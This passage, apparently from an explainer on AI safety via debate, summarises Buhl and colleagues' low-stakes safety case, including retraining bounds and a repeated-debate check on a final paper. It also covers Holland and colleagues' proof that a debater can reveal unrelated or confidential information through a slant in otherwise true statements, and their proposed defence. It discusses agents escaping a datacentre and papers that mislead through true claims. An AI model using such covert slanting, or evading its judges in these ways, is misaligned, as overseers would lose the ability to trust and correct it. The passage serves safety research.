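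To account for this danger, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and rely on the setting to limit the damage. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to continue a plan from one run to the next. Developers also run a debate on every action and regularly retrain the agent on the results, so it can't repeat a detectable bad action for long.

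Their definition of a *low-stakes* setting makes the role of retraining clearer. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the delay before the next retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. If the error rate after training is ε′, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per decision, ρ*k*/√*T* + ρε′. The first term shrinks as the system makes more decisions and learns from them, but the second doesn't. A developer may accept the remaining loss if ρ is the loss from a failed experiment. But if ρ is the loss from the agent escaping from the datacentre, even a very small ε′ may be too large, and retraining afterwards won't help.

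The final paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. Suppose there are five debates and their results are independent. A flawed paper with a 30% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only about 0.2% of the time, while a sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each would fail the check about 23% of the time. But a flawed paper will pass all five if its flaw depends on something the judge always gets wrong.

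In high-stakes settings, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because developers can't wait for a mistake and then correct it. Buhl and colleagues reply that some of the most important early work could be done in low-stakes settings, including research on how to make later systems safe. For riskier work, developers could debate several possible actions before the system takes any of them. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer errors where the consequences are severe, so the remaining errors would matter less. They are far from confident in these ideas, and say that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques. They also leave open how far honest answers to questions lead to good behaviour by an agent doing research.

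### When every answer is correct

A system can also win with correct answers while using the debate for another purpose. Holland and colleagues describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The honest debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. Nobody asked about the cause, and the judge may not notice learning anything about it. In other debates, the extra information might be something the debater should have kept confidential.

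Buhl and colleagues recognise a related gap in their plan. An agent's research paper might mislead readers even if all its claims are true, and a debate about whether it contains false claims might not reveal this. Debating each of the agent's actions as it prepares the paper would help somewhat, but many choices that are each harmless alone could still add up to harm.

Holland and colleagues study the problem mathematically in a version of doubly-efficient debate. Its rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies, because nobody can predict human judgments exactly. They prove that a debater can use this tolerance to reveal information unrelated to the question while barely changing its chance of winning. The amount revealed in each round may be tiny, but it adds up over a long debate. Larger distortions are riskier, because an honest opponent can challenge them. The paper contains no experiments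 with AI models, so it shows that the rules allow this behaviour, but not that trained debaters would adopt it.

Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent is free to point out a misleading choice of evidence. Irving and Askell list warnings about what might mislead the judge among the arguments a debater can make. This should work when a debater leaves out something that matters to the question. For example, if a research adviser doesn't mention a flaw in an experiment, Bob can win by offering advice that mentions it. In the bridge debate, however, Bob gains nothing by complaining about the hints, because the bridge is unsafe and he will lose anyway.

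Holland and colleagues therefore propose letting the opponent object that a series of statements leans consistently in one direction, as well as dispute single statements. The opponent would win if the judge confirmed the slant. They prove that a debater who keeps up a large enough slant would then almost always lose, while an unbiased debater with a true claim would still win at least three fifths of the time. Checking a longer series of statements exposes smaller slants but takes more of the judge's time, which debate is supposed to save.
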